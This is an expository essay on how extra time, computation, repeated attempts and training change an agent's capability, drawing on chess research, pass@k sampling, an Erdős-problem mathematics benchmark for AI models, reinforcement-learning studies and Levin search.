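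## How does capability change when an agent gets more time, computation or knowledge?

In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee hosted a blitz tournament as well as its prestigious chess tournament. Some players therefore met the same opponents twice, once with about three minutes for each move and once with about 7.5 seconds. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 104 pairs of these games, played by 20 grandmasters, and used a chess program to find the best move in each position.

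With three minutes, the grandmasters chose a move that the program rated below its own choice 20% of the time. With 7.5 seconds, this rose to 27%, and their mistakes were bigger, averaging 1.45 pawns instead of 0.98. The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn. But even with 7.5 seconds, they found a move that the program couldn't improve on in 73% of positions. So for these players, finding a good move in a few seconds is usually an actual capability, and the extra time helps in the minority of positions that need calculation.

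Researchers have disagreed about whether such losses are large. Vidulich and Tsang describe an older study of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, who played at a rating of 2750 in single matches but only 2646 when he faced several masters at once. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon considered this a slight drop. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues replied that the drop would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about sixtieth. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 100 points above her opponent should win 64% of the time, as Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) explain in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*.

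### Separating the clock from the position

Online games show an even bigger effect. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), the average loss per move rises from 0.60 of a pawn when players have plenty of time to 1.36 pawns when they have almost none. But players who are short of time may also be in more difficult positions. The researchers therefore trained a model to imitate human moves, with the clock as one of its inputs, and ran it on positions where people had been in time trouble. In the most urgent of these, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. When the researchers changed only the clock, to show plenty of time, the model's rate fell to 9.0%. If people respond to the clock as the model does, the clock causes about a fifth of their blunders in time trouble.

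*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that players in three-minute chess games blundered more often on the moves they spent longer on. This is probably because they stop to think when they don't know what to do, not because thinking makes them play worse. Russek and colleagues found support for this explanation in more than 12 million online games. Players took longer in positions where a chess program's deep search improved more on the move found by its shallow search. Stronger players matched their time to the position more closely.

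The cleanest way to test the effect of extra time is to compare a chess player's first idea with her final choice in the same position. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Jerad Moxley and colleagues in which players had five minutes per position and thought aloud. Their final moves were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions, where the stronger players kept their first idea only 22% of the time.

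Extra time also helps some people more than others. In the three-minute games, the blunder rate fell faster with additional time for highly rated players than for weaker ones. A beginner given ten more seconds may keep considering the same bad move instead of finding a better one.

### Practice and time

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied practice and time separately. Their game is a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Thirty people played against a computer in five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, enough for a player to score about 63% against her former self.

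The researchers fitted a model of planning to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead she looked, how often she overlooked something on the board, and how well she judged positions. They attributed about 36 of the 90 points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. Judgement didn't improve. The participants also played faster in later sessions, so they didn't improve just by spending more time. Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so these estimates depend on the model, but it also predicted people's response times and eye movements reasonably well.

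In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They looked further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play any better. Judging by the model, they overlooked more features of the board when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning. This is consistent with the results from Wijk aan Zee, where the slow games allowed 24 times as long per move as the fast ones. The experiment shows that more time helps only if a lack of time is limiting how well the player plays.

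A chess program can use extra time to search deeper, but each additional half-move (a move by one player) takes longer to search than the last. If each one multiplies the number of positions to examine by six, doubling the program's time adds only about 0.4 of a half-move, and searching 20 half-moves ahead instead of 10 takes about 60 million times as long. Doubling the time must also eventually improve play less, because no amount of search can improve on perfect play. In many positions, it already makes no difference. If taking an undefended queen is plainly best, a search of one move and a search of fifteen will both choose it.

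### A hundred attempts

One can also use extra computation to try again. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts pass@*k*.

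| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly certain | nearly certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it on an average score gives answers that are too high. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average score is 1%. With 100 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 43% of them, and it will never solve more than half, however many attempts it gets.

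Real tests show the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, an average gain of about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. If every attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, the model would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts, so its chances must have varied enormously from bug to bug.

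*FrontierMath Tier 4*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives a smaller example from 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, so it solved four of them in both runs. If all 48 had been equally hard for it, the two runs would probably have had at most one solved problem in common.

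### Knowing which attempt worked

A model that answers correctly 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it has to submit one of those answers and can't tell which is right, its chance of being correct is still 1%. Submitting the most common answer doesn't help if the right answer appears once and the same wrong answer appears 20 times.

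Brown and colleagues say that the gains carry over directly where a computer can check the answers, as with programs and formal proofs. Checking a program this way requires someone to have written good tests before the correct version exists. A slightly unreliable test takes away much of the benefit. Suppose a model's answers are right 1% of the time, and a test passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model makes up to 100 attempts and submits the first answer that passes, it succeeds about 43% of the time, compared with 63% with a perfect test. Even with unlimited attempts it can't do better than about 50%, because about half the answers that pass are wrong.

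Solving the problem may be an actual capability for an agent with a reliable test and enough time for 100 attempts. An agent with the same model but no test has only a potential capability, because it would need a way to recognise the right answer.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and more than 600 are still open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 conjectures that they considered especially interesting and difficult and asked AI models to prove or disprove them. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so successes were easy to recognise.

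Five models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Even the score of two depends on the spending limit of $300 per conjecture. Astra's prices weren't public when the test began, so the researchers used an older model's prices and by mistake let Astra spend up to $572 per conjecture. Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, but they excluded it because it was over the limit. The limit isn't a property of the problems or the model, and if it had been $500, the score would have been three.

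The researchers made further attempts with larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. For three of these five, the table shows how many attempts produced a proof or disproof within a given cost.

| Spent on the attempt | Problem 74 | Problem 126 | Problem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
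| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| $500 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| $1,500 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Solving problem 74 looks like an actual capability of Astra with $300, but not with $100. These figures are rough, because the attempts weren't identical and a model with a smaller budget might pace itself differently. Astra solved each of the remaining two problems, 548 and 571, in one of three attempts. It can solve them in some sense, but nobody could have relied on it to do so on any particular attempt.

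The failures are harder to interpret. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, usually two to five each, and solved none. For any single conjecture this is weak evidence, because a model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Together, the failures are stronger evidence. If the average chance per attempt had been even 2%, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%. All the attempts, including the successful ones, cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and added three solutions.

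According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's own attempts hadn't solved twelve of the 17, and Astra had failed at least once on each of those twelve. The proofs were reachable outcomes all along, and within weeks of the test some system had the actual capability to find them.

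### Does training add abilities?

AI companies often improve models through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

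They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version did.

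For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model still solves only one.

A base model might also get a numerical answer right by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model was already quite likely to produce the trained models' solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that training of this kind doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. But *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model,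 raised the success rate at every number of attempts, and the researchers think it teaches the model methods it didn't have.

The conclusion depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues admit that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution, and they reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is a fair reply, but the limit of a model's ability then depends on the number chosen. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will probably fail to solve it in 1,024 attempts and almost certainly solve it in 100,000. If training raises the success rate on that problem to 50%, it seems arbitrary whether to call this a new ability or an old one made reliable.

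*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training that follows a curriculum. The order of problems might matter because this kind of training needs successes to reinforce. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem in a training batch. If it solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, all eight will nearly always fail. Training on easier problems first could raise its chances on the hard one. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training or better exploration would change their result. When they increased the attempts from eight to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems, but the base model still overtook it.

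Whether or not training produces new reasoning, it gives a model actual capabilities in the ordinary sense. A user who asks one question and can't check the answer doesn't benefit from knowing that the base model would have been right once in 100 tries.

### A search that finds everything

There is a more systematic method than random text. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that finds a solution to any problem whose solutions a computer can check, provided that some program produces one. The search doesn't need to know which program. It tries all of them, giving more time to the shorter ones:

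1. In round *i*, run every program of up to *i* bits. A program of length *l* gets 2^(*i* − *l*) steps.
2. Check whatever each program produces.
3. If nothing passes, start the next round, in which every program gets twice as long.

In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, round *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps in total. Suppose a program of length *l* produces a solution, and running it and checking the result takes *t* steps. The search then finishes within about

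4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps.

The factor 4 × 2^*l* doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the running time of Levin's search grows no faster than the best method's, even if nobody has discovered that method. But the factor is enormous even for a short program. For a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, 2^1000 is about 10^301. If this program solves the problem in a second, the search might need 4 × 10^301 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

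Levin's search does no better on Maisy's safe. A ten-digit combination takes about 34 bits to write down, so the search has to get through roughly as many programs as there are combinations. A laptop running Levin's search has a method for every checkable problem that any program can solve, but nobody would say the laptop can solve them just because it has that method.

### Being able and becoming able

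Someone who speaks no Polish receives a letter in Polish. She can't translate it today, but she could learn the language and translate it within two years. If the translation isn't due for two years, and she would reliably stick to her lessons, then translating it by the deadline is already an actual capability of hers. Learning Polish is a step in her plan, like reading the piece of paper with the combination before dialling it. If the translation is due today, she has only the ability to become able to translate it.

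An agent that can't yet do a task may lack information, a good method, time or equipment. Maisy needs ten digits, Boris needs a better method or much more time, and Charley, on his Arctic expedition, needs a piano. Learning a skill usually takes a lot of time or computation once and little afterwards, whereas extra search takes the same amount every time. A model that solves each problem in a set 1% of the time, and can reliably test its answers, needs about 100 attempts per problem. After training that raises this rate to 50%, it needs about two. For 10,000 problems, that is 20,000 attempts instead of a million, and the computation saved may easily exceed the computation used in training.

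Whether an agent becomes able to do something may also depend on other people. A distilled model runs on the same computer as before, so whatever it can now do reliably was already a potential capability in the narrower sense. But the base model needed somebody to supply a stronger model and carry out the training.

People are sometimes wrong about what an agent could learn. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a project in which researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was all that kept chimpanzees from learning a language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

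### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, what she knows of her language, from her *performance*, what she does with it on a given occasion. Most English speakers know the grammar of "The key that the neighbour that the postman likes lost is under the mat," but stumble over it because they run out of working memory. With a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the postman likes the neighbour, the neighbour lost the key, and the key is under the mat. More memory wouldn't help someone who speaks only English understand a sentence in Mandarin, because she doesn't know the language.

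The best argument for sometimes disregarding resource limits is that a failure caused by tiredness or a short memory misleads us about what an agent knows. For instance, babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity and lacked only the control of their hands to show it.

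He recommends the same care in comparing people with machines. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each. For example, an image-recognition program that has to choose from a fixed list of objects can't answer "nothing in particular", so it may label a meaningless pattern "armadillo", which looks like a bizarre mistake. A fairer test would make people choose from the same list. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns about the opposite error of comparing a machine's actual performance with an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

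The Erdős problems raise the same issue, because a model has to find a proof and also write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a proof and still score nothing because it ran out of money while writing it in Lean. Someone who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics should discount that as a performance limit, but it is a failure for someone who needs a machine-checked proof for $300.

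Chomsky's distinction doesn't specify how many limits to remove. English speakers need only a pencil and a minute for the sentence about the key. But Boris would make no mistakes at chess if he had unlimited paper and time, so by the same reasoning perfect chess is part of his competence. The same is true of every child who has learned how the pieces move. One can avoid this conclusion by relaxing a particular limit by a stated amount and checking whether the agent then succeeds. English speakers pass this test on the sentence when they are given a pencil, but an extra hour still won't let Boris play perfect chess.
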